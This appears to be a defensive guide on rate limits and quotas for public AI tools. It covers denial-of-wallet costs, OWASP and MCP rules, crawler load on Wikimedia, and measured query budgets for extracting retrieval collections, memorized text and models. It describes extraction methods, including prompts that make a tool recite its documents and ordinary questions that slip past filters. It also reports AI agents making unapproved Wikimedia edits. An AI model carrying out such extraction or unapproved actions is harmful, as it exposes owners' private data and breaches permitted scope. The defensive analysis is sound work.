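# Rate limits and usage quotas for public AI tools: protection against abuse and data extraction

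## Why a tool that only answers questions needs limits

Public AI tools let anyone put questions to a language model. Many are read-only, which means that they return answers or records but cannot change data or act for the user, for example by deleting a file or sending an email. Operators commonly cap use of these tools too, even though heavy use may seem harmless. A rate limit caps how fast one user may make requests, for example 10 a minute. A quota caps total use over a longer period, for example 50 questions a day.

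A small public body might offer a free public assistant that answers questions from 1,000 documents, such as its guides and reports. When someone asks a question, the software searches the collection for the few passages closest to it and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a tool that uses it is a retrieval tool. People can use the assistant through a web page or send it requests from a program through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one piece of software sends requests to another. The web page usually sends its questions through the same API, so a visitor with a little programming skill can write a script that skips the page.

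The owner rents the language model from a supplier that charges by the token. Models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one.

Even without write access, a public AI tool exposes its owner to three losses. Each answer costs money, one user can crowd out the others, and someone can collect enough individually harmless answers to copy the model or data behind the tool.

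### Money and availability

Suppose the supplier charges $2 per million text tokens read and $10 per million written. For a typical question, the model reads 5,000 tokens, mostly retrieved passages, and writes 1,000. Each costs one cent, so an answer costs two cents. A person who asks ten questions in an afternoon costs the owner 20 cents.

A script that asks five questions a second makes 432,000 requests a day, and the tool's owner pays $8,640 for them. The table shows how each kind of cap would affect that script if it ran all day from a single account.

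| Cap on the account | Requests a day | Cost to the owner a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 432,000 | $8,640 |
| Rate limit of 10 a minute | 14,400 | $288 |
| Quota of 50 a day | 50 | $1 |

The rate limit removes most of the cost but still leaves $288 a day, because a script can keep sending questions at the permitted speed without stopping. The quota caps the cost at a dollar, but without the rate limit, the script could send all 50 questions within ten seconds.

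Security practitioners use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack in which someone runs up the owner's bill until the owner pays or shuts down the service. The attack works because sending requests costs far less than answering them. An ordinary laptop can send five short requests a second at almost no cost. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for products that let an adversary consume excessive resources "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work".

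The owner of a public assistant can face the same bill without an attack. In an article from the security company ReversingLabs, Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, points out that one request to an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. He adds that the agent may retry a failed step repeatedly. If that step is a call to the public assistant, the assistant's owner pays for the repeated calls.

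About the same volume of requests also makes the tool unavailable to other users. If the assistant can work on 20 answers at once and each takes four seconds, it finishes five answers a second. The script sends five questions a second, which takes up all of that capacity, so everyone else waits or gets an error.

The owner can reduce one of these losses by accepting more of the other. Renting more capacity keeps the service up but increases the bill. A hard spending cap at the supplier limits the bill but can take the service down. With a cap of $500 a day, the script uses up the money after 25,000 requests, or about 83 minutes, and the assistant is down for the remaining 22 hours. Only a limit on each user's share avoids this trade-off, and it works only if the owner can tell users apart.

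### Information

Every answer the assistant gives is meant to disclose a little of the collection. Extraction means using a tool's ordinary answers to copy the material behind it. The extractor doesn't have to break into the system and needs only the same access as other visitors.

If each answer draws on three documents and none comes up twice, the script needs at least 334 questions to reach all 1,000. Real extractors need more, because their questions keep bringing back documents they have already seen and one answer rarely gives a document's full text. Even several times as many questions would still be a small number. The 334 answers cost the owner $6.68 and take the script 67 seconds, which nobody watching the monthly bill or the server load would notice.

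The caps in the table also give less protection against copying. At 10 questions a minute, 334 questions take 34 minutes, and at 50 a day they take a week. Choosing a cap to control spending therefore settles very little about copying. A cap meant to limit copying has to be based on measurements of how many queries an extraction takes.

An extractor can copy from the language model as well as from the documents. The model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text. A competitor can also copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The competitor collects many thousands of questions and answers and trains a new model to answer in the same way. When the tool's owner rents the model, distillation mainly harms the company that built it.

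### What the security guidance asks for

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. It puts overload, runaway cost and the copying of models under one heading. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes applications that let users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model, and gives seven examples. Four are ways to exhaust a service or its budget:

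- floods of inputs of varying length
- denial of wallet
- a steady stream of inputs too long for the model to take in
- single queries that are unusually expensive to process

The other three are forms of theft. An attacker may query the API until the outputs are enough to rebuild part of the model, train a functionally equivalent model on the outputs, or exploit the way the application filters inputs to learn about the model's internals.

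The grouping makes sense, because all seven examples depend on the owner's failure to limit how much, or what, a user can make the model process. But none of them covers copying a document collection through a retrieval tool, which is the risk for the assistant with 1,000 documents. OWASP covers retrieval in a separate entry, on weaknesses in the databases that such tools search, so an owner who consults only Unbounded Consumption could miss the loss that matters most.

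OWASP lists fifteen controls. Six of them govern volume:

- a maximum input size
- rate limits and user quotas
- active management of how much any one user or request consumes
- timeouts and throttling for expensive operations
- a ceiling on queued actions, with capacity that grows under load
- a design that degrades under strain instead of failing outright

Three more controls are meant to prevent copying. The owner can watermark outputs, train the model to detect extraction attempts, and withhold the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next text token, which reveal far more to a copier than the words do. The tenth is logging and monitoring to catch unusual consumption. The remaining five are general security practices: restricting the model's access to internal networks, filtering out text tokens known to make models misbehave, controlling who can reach the model files,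 keeping an inventory of models, and automating deployment with approvals. OWASP gives no figures for any of the limits.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August, in which Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote of practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest, so the rise is better evidence of growing concern among practitioners than of growing damage.

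Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP no longer considers a cap on the number of requests sufficient, and quotes the new entry on attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Because some models reason at length before answering and agents can turn one request into many, the number of requests no longer reliably reflects their cost. Longer answers show the effect on a small scale. At the prices assumed for the assistant, a visitor who asks for 5,000 text tokens of answer instead of 1,000 triples the cost of a single request, to $0.06. OWASP now recommends hard spending caps, controls that count text tokens, and circuit breakers that stop an agent stuck in a loop.

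A companion guide, OWASP's *Input threats*, is more explicit about extraction. It says rate limits serve to prevent exhaustion and "to severely slow down experimentation", which includes harvesting a model's answers to copy it and extracting its training data. Limits make attacks harder and give someone more time to notice them, but OWASP does not claim that they stop a patient extractor. The guide also allows exceptions where a refusal could do harm, as in emergency dispatch.

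OWASP's lists are advice. A stricter rule applies to owners who open their tools to other people's AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. If the public body published its assistant as an MCP server, anyone's agent could call it while working on a larger task. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a section of the current version of the standard, dated 28 July 2026, states that servers MUST "rate limit tool invocations", as well as check inputs, control access and sanitize outputs. In technical standards, a capitalized MUST marks an absolute requirement. The section makes no exception for read-only tools, and its sample tool only looks up the weather. The March 2025 version already contained the same rule (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

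The requirement also does not define whose calls to count, and it sets no number, so a limit of a million calls a second would technically satisfy it.

The standard's requirements for logging are weaker still. The tools section says that clients, the programs that make the calls, SHOULD log tool use "for audit purposes", which is only a recommendation. It places no such duty on the server, even though the server's owner is the one with something to lose. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes a feature of that name that lets servers send diagnostic messages to clients. This feature doesn't record who asked what, and the July version deprecates it. A server owner could therefore follow the tools section fully and have no record of an extraction.

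The July release makes limits easier to apply. According to the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), each web request must now name the tool it calls in a header, the labelled part at the front of the request, so a rate limiter can count calls per tool without reading the body. The release also removed protocol-level sessions, so a tool's owner can no longer use them to count calls.

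### What crawlers cost Wikimedia

The best-documented case of strain on a public read-only service is the Wikimedia Foundation, the donor-funded non-profit that runs Wikipedia. It mostly serves pages and records without using a language model, but the same mechanism applies to public AI tools.

In 2025, Petrillo and Müller told internet engineers in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that Wikimedia's bandwidth use had risen by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots. *Mining the commons*, a later policy article, ties the 50 percent to multimedia downloads in particular. Bots accounted for 35 percent of pageviews but 65 percent of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres around the world, and these copies take fewer resources to serve. Human readers mostly get them because they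 tend to want the same pages at the same time. Crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and those requests go on to the main data centres.

An AI assistant is at a greater disadvantage because two visitors rarely phrase a question the same way. The model has to write nearly every answer from scratch, which makes almost all of the assistant's traffic expensive.

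On 5 October 2026, Wikimedia reported that AI agents it links to OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its public APIs and crawled millions of pages. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) adds that most of this traffic went to Wikidata, a fact database, and Wikimedia Commons, a media library. The agents also made some unapproved edits, but the volume of requests worried the foundation most.

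Hundreds of thousands of the queries went to the Wikidata Query Service, a public interface that researchers and developers use to search the database. Wikimedia believes the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, though the outage could have had other causes. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that during the outage half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The script in the example also sends hundreds of thousands of queries in a single day.

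### When the data is already public

Some people object that limits on access to public information protect nothing and do harm. Tori Noble, writing for the technology site Techdirt in June 2026, calls automated access to public information a central value of the open internet. Journalists, researchers and archives depend on it, and she suspects that some site operators restrict bots to defend their revenue. *Mining the commons* raises a similar worry about Wikimedia, saying that its paid-access deals with large technology companies look "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing-off of a shared resource for private gain.

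The objection is right about information that is already public. If the public body offers all 1,000 documents for download, a visitor who reconstructs them through the assistant has taken nothing, so preventing reconstruction cannot justify a limit. Cost and availability are still reasons for one. Noble herself grants that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and Petrillo and Müller summarize Wikimedia's position: "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." For an owner in that position, publishing the whole collection as a single file is better than a tight cap. A well-behaved heavy user then has no reason to question the assistant thousands of times. Bulk downloads do not stop every crawler, however. Willison (2025) complained that companies were crawling Wikipedia although it offers a comprehensive set of them.

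The owner has to check that all the data is public, because often only most of a collection is. The 1,000 documents may include drafts, licensed reports, or files with personal details that somebody indexed by mistake. The model behind the assistant is usually not public, even if the documents are.

Which users the owner needs to worry about depends on whether the collection is public. Someone who asks 40 questions a day for a month could end up with every document while staying within a quota of 50 a day. If the collection is fully public, this costs the owner $24 and does no other harm. If it is private, that user has extracted all of it without exceeding the quota.

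## Counting the queries needed to copy a document collection

The number of queries needed to copy a document collection depends on how much of it the extractor wants. Coverage is the share of the collection that the tool has drawn on in answering a series of queries. If an assistant has drawn on 500 of its 1,000 documents to answer 200 queries, coverage is 50 percent. The extractor's query budget is the number of queries they can make before someone stops them or their money runs out. A limit helps against copying only if it keeps that budget below the number of queries the extractor needs.

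### The floor

If a collection holds N documents and each answer draws on k of them, full coverage takes at least N/k queries. The assistant has 1,000 documents and draws on three per answer, so full coverage takes at least 334 questions, as worked out earlier. Many tools draw on more documents per answer. With k = 10, covering all 1,000 documents takes at least 100 questions, and covering 70 percent takes at least 70.

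N has to count the units the tool retrieves. Researchers usually treat each document as one unit, but most deployed tools split long documents into passages and search those. If the assistant's documents average 20 passages each, N is 20,000 for someone who wants the full text, and the minimum number of questions rises to 6,667. The minimum for retrieving one passage from every document is still 334.

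Repeated documents raise the number of questions needed above the minimum. Suppose each answer draws on ten documents picked at random from the 1,000. Each question then has a 99 percent chance of missing any given document, so the expected coverage after B questions is 1 − 0.99^B. Copying half the collection takes 69 questions instead of 50, and copying 90 percent takes 230 instead of 90. The last documents take the most questions because by then nearly everything in an answer is a repeat.

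Real retrieval is more uneven than a random draw. A general guide comes up often because it matches many questions, while a report on an obscure subject comes up only when someone asks about that subject. An extractor who doesn't know the report exists may never send a query that retrieves it.

### Diminishing returns

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats extraction as a known mathematical problem called adaptive stochastic coverage. The extractor asks a question, the tool answers using a hidden set of documents, and the extractor uses the answer to choose the next question. The extractor aims to reach as many different documents as possible within a fixed number of questions.

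Extraction has diminishing returns because the expected number of new documents from a given question can only stay the same or fall as more questions are asked. A question about pensions might return ten new documents if asked at the start. After 300 other questions, it would return the same ten, but the extractor may already have seen seven of them.

When returns diminish in this way, a greedy rule of always asking the question expected to return the most new documents works well. A standard theorem guarantees that this rule achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions. If the best strategy could cover 80 percent of a collection in 500 questions, the greedy rule would cover at least 50 percent of the collection on average.

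The guarantee assumes that the extractor can work out the expected gain of every possible question. Nobody outside the tool can, because they can't see the collection or the list of documents behind an answer. Yao and colleagues' program, RAGCrawler, estimates the gains from the answers it receives, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. The proof also assumes that every question uses the same amount of the extractor's budget and that the tool handles each question independently of earlier ones. An owner can break the last assumption by restricting an account based on what it has already received.

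An owner therefore cannot use the theorem to work out a safe number of queries. The theorem suggests that an extractor can do well by choosing one question at a time, without planning far ahead, but experiments are needed to show how well this works in practice.

### Measured budgets

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each of four public collections: COVID-19 research papers, computer science papers, consumer health articles, and patients' questions with doctors' replies. They built retrieval tools on these samples with four language models, set k to 10, and allowed 1,000 questions. RAGCrawler reached an average coverage of 66.8 percent, compared with 46.1 and 9.6 percent for two earlier extraction methods.

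They then raised the cap to 5,000 questions, using one of the four models, and recorded how many questions RAGCrawler needed to pass each level of coverage. The table compares those counts with the floor and the random draw. The last column shows the cost of reaching 70 percent coverage at $20 per 1,000 requests, a rate that Yao and colleagues take from Google's Vertex AI Search.

| Collection of 1,000 documents | Queries for 50% | Queries for 70% | Queries for 90% | Price of 70% |
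|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (k = 10) | 50 | 70 | 90 | $1.40 |
| Random draw (k = 10) | 69 | 120 | 230 | $2.40 |
| Patient–doctor exchanges | 209 | 568 | 2,434 | $11.36 |
| Consumer health articles | 200 | 595 | 1,753 | $11.90 |
| Computer science papers | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 | $23.26 |
| COVID-19 papers | 1,107 | 4,040 | over 5,000 | $80.80 |

Covering 70 percent of even the hardest of these collections costs less than $100. The extractor's own language model adds between 33 and 53 cents per collection. If the tool is free, the extractor pays no request charges. The assistant in the earlier example costs its owner the same two cents per answer, so the last column is also roughly what the extraction would cost the owner.

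Questions put to the consumer health articles had diminishing returns. The first 200 questions reached 500 documents, or 2.5 new ones per question. The next 200 documents took 395 questions, and the 200 after that took 1,158, or about six per new document. Copying half of a collection takes far fewer queries than copying nearly all of it.

For 70 percent coverage, the measured budgets are 8 to 58 times the floor. All four collections had the same N and k, so an owner can't predict from the floor alone which end of that range to expect. Knowing the subject matter isn't enough either, because coverage also depends on the model that the tool uses to match questions to documents. When Yao and colleagues replaced that model, coverage of the COVID-19 papers after 1,000 questions rose from 49.4 to 76.5 percent, while coverage of the patient–doctor exchanges fell by 7.9 points.

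The figures also vary between research groups. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the COVID-19 set-up, ran RAGCrawler on it for 1,000 questions and measured 73.4 percent coverage, compared with the 49.4 percent Yao and colleagues had measured. Published query budgets are precise enough to distinguish hundreds of queries from tens of thousands, but an owner shouldn't set a cap just below one of them.

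The extractor doesn't need much skill or equipment. RAGCrawler did about as well when Yao and colleagues ran it with a small model that anyone can download. It also worked without a description of the collection's topic, because one opening question produced a rough one.

### Larger collections

There is much less evidence about collections of more than 1,000 documents. Yao and colleagues also tested 2,000 documents from each of two collections, with up to 5,000 questions, but they published the results only as a chart, without query counts.

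The floor grows in proportion to N. If the multiples of 8 to 58 also held for 100,000 documents with k = 10, 70 percent coverage would take between about 57,000 and 404,000 queries and cost between $1,100 and $8,100. This is a guess, because a larger collection on the same subject has more near-identical documents that match each question, which could raise or lower the multiple.

For a large collection, a low percentage can also hide a serious leak. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that asks only ordinary-looking questions, on data that included 112,000 patient–doctor exchanges. They write that it extracts over 91 percent of text chunks, but the matching figure in their results is the share of retrieved documents that were new, not coverage, the share of the collection copied. At four documents per answer, the number they give for some of their tests, their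 256 questions could reach at most 1,024 records, or less than 1 percent of the 112,000. For a hospital, though, exposing 900 patient records would be a disaster at any percentage, so an owner of sensitive records should count the records exposed and ignore coverage.

The method may also be less efficient than Wang and colleagues reported. In their tests without defences, 58 to 87 percent of the documents retrieved were new, depending on the collection. When Qi, Sahu and colleagues reran the method on four collections under their own conditions, an average of 24.5 percent were new (*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, 2026).

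### What the extractor ends up with

Coverage counts a document as soon as the tool draws on it, even if the answer uses only one sentence, so an extractor can reach high coverage and still have very little of the original text. Coşğun and colleagues checked this on five tools with 1,000 documents each. They counted a document as recovered if the extracted text shared at least about half of its wording, in order, with the original. After 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler had covered between 38.4 and 84.1 percent of the collections but had recovered at most 1 percent of the documents. RAGCrawler asked ordinary questions, and the tools answered in their own words.

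Paraphrased answers can still be useful because they contain the facts. To measure how useful, Yao and colleagues built substitute tools from the answers RAGCrawler had collected and asked each about 2,000 test questions. The substitutes answered 38 percent of the questions about COVID-19 papers, 38 percent about computer science papers and 53 percent about consumer health, and declined the rest. Their answers were moderately close in meaning to the original tool's, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70 on a scale where 1 is identical. The substitutes cost about $20 in queries but are poor replacements for a paid product.

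Coverage is also a weak predictor of the substitute's quality. One of the earlier methods covered 51 percent of the computer science papers, yet the substitute built from its answers could respond to fewer than 2 percent of the test questions. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the method concentrating on one region of the collection.

Wang and colleagues got mixed results from their own substitutes. They asked 512 questions of a tool with 1,000 entries about Pokémon, a subject they chose because language models know little about it. The substitute got 43 percent of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 94 percent for the original collection. On a medical test, in which the tool had to name a condition from its symptoms, the substitute scored 38 percent and the original 41. The small gap on the medical test may not mean the copy was good, because the original was itself wrong more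 often than right.

A collection that takes many ordinary questions to copy may take far fewer if the tool will reproduce its documents on request. Coşğun and colleagues' own method, SNAPRAG, instructs the tool to reproduce the text it retrieves. It recovered half of each of five 1,000-document collections, nearly word for word, in 997, 942, 453, 219 and 208 queries. The COVID-19 papers took 219 queries, whereas RAGCrawler had needed 1,107 just to cover half of them. Owners should therefore stop the tool from reproducing documents on request before they work out a cap.

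The tools in these experiments ran on models from 2024, many of them small. A newer model may be better at refusing to recite its documents, but it will still answer ordinary questions, which is what the tool is for.

### Why filters miss ordinary questions

Owners can screen questions for signs of extraction, which works well against people who ask for the documents outright. Wang and colleagues combined a check for malicious intent, a keyword filter, and an instruction telling the model not to comply. Three earlier extraction methods then got nothing from any of the five collections tested. The defences barely affected the ordinary-looking questions, which drew a useful reply between 59 and 93 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 94 percent with no defence. Blocking answers that repeated too much of the source text also made little difference to these questions.

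The filter has to look specifically for extraction. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, to screen the inputs and outputs of their five tools. It blocked between 1 and 41 percent of SNAPRAG's queries, even though every query openly instructed the tool to copy out the documents. SNAPRAG still recovered between 51 and 96 percent of each collection.

Ordinary questions get through because each one is harmless on its own. A question about how doctors diagnose genetic disorders could come from a student or from someone copying the collection. When Yao and colleagues had a language model judge the intent of RAGCrawler's questions, it flagged 1.07 percent of them.

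Looking at several questions together has helped only a little so far. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on sequences of queries and adapted another that looks for drift in meaning. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, meaning that a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of legitimate requests or users, the first caught 24 percent of the ordinary-looking extraction and the second caught 11 percent. Most public services would find that false-positive rate unacceptable. At a rate of 1 percent, the first caught 3 percent and the second caught none. Both detectors caught nearly all of the extraction by two older methods.

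Qi and colleagues' benchmark, which ran six extraction methods against four defences under the same conditions, supports this. Blocking suspicious queries stopped most attempts by every method except the one that uses ordinary questions, but that method recovered less of the text. On a collection of Chinese medical dialogues, its answers scored 0.23 out of 100 for overlap with the source documents, compared with 53 and 61 for two methods that involve demanding the text. The scoring exaggerates the gap because it compares each ordinary answer with all of the retrieved documents joined together, but Coşğun and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

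The other defences in the benchmark each protect something and cost something:

- **Summarizing.** The owner instructs the model to summarize what it retrieves. On a Vietnamese medical collection, this cut one method's overlap score from 100 to about 4. It protects the wording of the documents, but the facts still get out.
- **A relevance threshold.** The tool ignores documents that match the question poorly. A mild threshold hurts methods that send strange or random text, but has little effect on natural questions. A strict one stops nearly all extraction, and also stops the tool from finding many documents that legitimate users need.
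- **Rewriting the collection.** The owner has a model reword every document before the tool can search it. This protected the text better than summarizing did. Qi and colleagues put the cost at $1.60 and two hours for 1,300 short entries, and about $6,100 and more than ten days for 517,000 emails.

Rewriting takes the least work for small collections, which caps on volume protect least. It suits an owner who wants to protect licensed wording, but it doesn't protect the information itself, which remains in the reworded documents. Planting marker text among the retrieved passages, the approach in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), is also aimed at extractors who want a faithful copy. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection.

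### Making a copy take more queries

The most direct way to increase the minimum number of queries needed is to return fewer documents per answer. Yao and colleagues varied this number on the COVID-19 papers and measured coverage after 1,000 questions. Coverage was about 28 percent with five documents per answer, 49 percent with ten, and just over 60 percent with twenty. Going from ten documents to five therefore cut coverage by more than 40 percent. They didn't measure the effect on legitimate answers, which may get worse when a question needs several sources. Returning fewer documents also isn't a complete defence, since Wang and colleagues found that extraction still worked reasonably well with only two per answer.

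How much an extractor can copy also depends on how the owner stores the documents. Qi and colleagues found that every method extracted less from fixed-length passages than from whole records, because splitting the text scatters related information and the overlap between passages produces repeats. Converting the documents into short statements of fact increased extraction, because each statement gives the extractor more information in fewer words.

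Some features that improve a tool's answers also help extractors. In one common design, a model rewrites each question before the search to make it clearer and remove hostile instructions. This raised RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69 to 74 percent, because clearer questions retrieved more varied documents. Yao and colleagues had expected the rewriting to act as a defence.

None of these measures does much to protect a small collection. For the assistant, with 1,000 documents and k = 3, copying half of the collection takes at least 167 questions. Yao and colleagues' easiest collections needed about four times the minimum, which would be roughly 670 questions here. A class of 30 students who each ask 22 questions during a project would send nearly as many, and one account with a quota of 50 a day could send that many in two weeks. A cap on volume therefore can't stop the extractor without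 also blocking the class, unless the owner can also tell one user from many or see which documents the questions retrieve.

Query caps work better for large collections. With k = 3, copying half of a collection of 100,000 documents takes at least 16,667 questions, and probably several times that. Few legitimate users ask nearly that many, so a cap can be set well above their needs and still prevent one account from copying most of the collection. It won't prevent someone from taking a few hundred chosen records.

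Owners can replace these borrowed multiples with their own measurement because, unlike an extractor, they can see which documents each answer draws on. They can have a language model write several hundred varied questions on the collection's subject, put them to the tool, and plot coverage against the number of questions. This test will probably overestimate the number of queries an extractor needs. On the patient–doctor exchanges, Wang and colleagues found that 45 percent of the documents retrieved by simple questions like these were new, compared with 88 percent for their full method. A skilled extractor might therefore need only half as many queries as the owner's test indicates.

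## Counting the queries needed to extract training text or copy a model

An extractor can also target the language model itself, either to recover text it memorized in training or to copy its abilities. Unlike a collection, these targets don't have a fixed number of documents from which to calculate the queries needed. Someone seeking a memorized passage may request it a thousand times, because the model might produce it on the next try. Someone copying a model's abilities has no list to complete and wants to keep improving the copy.

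### Memorized training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge quantity of text, and can then reproduce some of it word for word. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) note in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that people have extracted emails, code and long passages from models they could reach only through an API. People usually extract a passage by giving the model the words that come before it and letting the model continue. Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from production models with prompts that repeated one word, such as "poem".

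The risk matters most to an owner who trained the model or part of it. The public body in the running example rents its model, so memorized text is mainly its supplier's problem. But if it had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on its own case files, the assistant might output personal details that appear in none of the 1,000 documents.

A model often answers the same prompt differently each time because it gives every possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A passage the model has partly memorized may come out wrong 900 times before it comes out right. A quota makes extraction less likely by limiting the number of tries.

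### The chance of success after many tries

Let p be the highest chance that any single try produces the passage, whatever prompt the extractor uses. Each try then fails with a probability of at least 1 − p, and n tries all fail with a probability of at least (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. An extractor who learns from earlier tries can't exceed this bound, because p is already the chance of success with the best possible prompt.

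If p is 1/1,024, the extractor has at most a 9 percent chance of having the passage after 100 tries, and at most a 62 percent chance after 1,000. Those 1,000 tries cost the assistant's owner $20 and take 20 days with a quota of 50 a day.

Liu, Evans and Xiong turn this into a measure of protection. A model behind an API has (l,b)-inextractability if an extractor needs at least 2^b tries, on average, to obtain any protected passage of at least l tokens. The owner chooses l to suit the material, with a large value for paragraphs of a book and a small one for phone numbers. Each increase of one in b doubles the number of tries, just as each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it. If each try has probability p of producing a passage, extracting it takes 1/p tries on average, so p = 1/1,024 corresponds to b = 10.

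The table applies the formula to one account that uses its whole quota of 50 questions a day on a single passage. The percentages are upper limits.

| b | Average tries needed | Chance within 30 days | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.14% | 1.7% |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

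A tighter quota makes a large difference only to passages near the middle of this range. At b = 10, cutting the quota from 50 a day to five lowers the chance of extracting the passage within 30 days from 77 to 14 percent. At b = 20, the passage is fairly safe even at 50 a day if each person has only one account, but a party with 1,000 accounts could make a million tries in three weeks.

No quota can protect text that the model reproduces on the first try (b = 0). If a model had memorized a 130,000-token novel this thoroughly and wrote 1,000 tokens per answer, a user could extract the whole book in 130 answers, or three days at 50 answers a day. Any quota low enough to prevent this would make the tool useless to everyone else. The owner has to deal with such text in other ways, such as removing it before training, training the model not to recite it, or interrupting answers that overlap with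 it.

The average number of tries can also make a passage seem safer than it is, because a lucky extractor can get it on the first try. To be 99 percent sure of getting it, an extractor needs about 4.6 times the average. Because the definition covers any protected passage, the easiest passage to extract determines b for the whole set. One memorized paragraph in a library of a million gives the library a b of zero, so an owner learns more from the values for individual passages.

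Extractors who will accept any protected passage have an easier task. If each of M passages has a chance of at most 2^−b of appearing in one try, the chance that the try produces any of them is at most M × 2^−b, which effectively lowers b by up to log2 M. With 1,000 protected passages at b = 20, the guaranteed minimum for the average number of tries falls from about a million to about 1,000. This bound is pessimistic because a prompt that works well for one passage will rarely be the best prompt for the other 999.

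### Estimating the chance for a real passage

Measuring p by brute force would take millions of queries per passage. Liu, Evans and Xiong estimate it by running the known text through the model once and noting how highly the model ranks the correct token at each position.

Many APIs let users restrict the model to the k most likely next tokens and adjust how randomly it picks among them. If the correct token ranks third, an ideal extractor would set k to three and raise the randomness, giving that token about a one in three chance of being picked. In general, a token of rank r has at most a 1/r chance, and multiplying these limits for every token in the passage gives an upper limit on p.

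If the model ranks every correct token in a 50-token passage first, p is 1 and b is 0. If it ranks 40 first and ten second, p is (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. If those ten rank fourth instead, p drops to about one in a million. A few moderately surprising tokens therefore protect a passage from extraction much better than any plausible quota.

The method is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes an extractor who knows all the text before the passage and changes the settings for every token, which nobody could do without already having the passage. The estimate is still useful to an owner who has both the model and the protected text, because it takes little computation and tends to overstate the risk of extraction.

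Liu, Evans and Xiong tested open models, mostly Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They looked at about 900,000 overlapping 50-token passages from a collection of web pages. Under a fixed and fairly common setting, in which the model picks each token from the 40 most likely, the extractable share levelled off at about 1.5 percent, even with 100,000 tries per passage. In the remaining passages, at least one correct token often ranked below fortieth, so the model could never pick it under that setting. For those passages, the sampling setting gave more protection than a limit on tries would have.

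The passages most at risk were either highly repetitive or highly distinctive. Form emails and standard notices are so repetitive that the model can regenerate them almost automatically, while distinctive text is vulnerable because very few continuations fit its opening. Owners often delete near-duplicates from training data to reduce memorization, but Liu, Evans and Xiong warn that aggressive deletion can backfire by making the remaining text more distinctive. Books and code were more extractable than other material, and text tended to be easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones. Production models are much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests, which is a reason for concern, although their developers also train them not to reproduce memorized text.

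On an older model fine-tuned on company emails, prompts optimized by a program barely outperformed the 50 tokens that preceded the passage in the original, and they took hundreds of times as many queries to prepare. An extractor with a limited number of queries would do better to repeat a plain prompt.

### How much further training helps

Liu, Evans and Xiong also tested defences, with a set of books as the protected text. In the original Llama model, 20 percent of passages were extractable at b = 32. The share fell to 0.4 percent after two rounds of further training, one to make the model follow instructions and one to discourage it from reproducing training text. With API limits as well, it fell to 0.03 percent.

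At b = 32, a passage counts as extractable if the ideal extractor would need no more than 4.3 billion tries on average. At the assistant's two cents per answer, extracting one passage could cost up to $86 million. A real extractor would therefore get far less than 20 percent from this model, but the fifty-fold drop is still good evidence that the training works.

The API limits in this result are apparently limits on m, which the paper defines as the number of most likely next tokens whose probabilities the API reveals, rather than rate limits. With fewer probabilities, the extractor has less information for choosing the settings. The wording leaves some doubt, because the paper also says the defence assumes the owner can attribute queries to individuals, which would suit a cap on queries better. Either way, an owner shouldn't cite the 0.03 percent as proof that a quota works. The paper also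 suggests rate-limiting users whose queries look like probing, but gives no measurements for that.

Some owners might rely instead on differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record changes the model much. It is designed to stop outsiders from telling whether a particular record was in the training data. Preventing extraction is a different goal, and Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that achieving either goal does not guarantee the other. For example, a model can be very likely to produce a famous paragraph even if removing one copy of it from the training data would change nothing. In their experiments, training with differential privacy reduced extraction, but making the privacy guarantee stricter did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, and short passages remained especially vulnerable.

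### From stealing parameters to copying abilities

Early attempts to copy models tried to recover their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Tramèr and colleagues described the approach in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The parameters of simple models are easy to recover. For example, a model that scores loan applications as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a constant has 11 parameters, so 11 well-chosen queries that return exact scores are enough to calculate them all.

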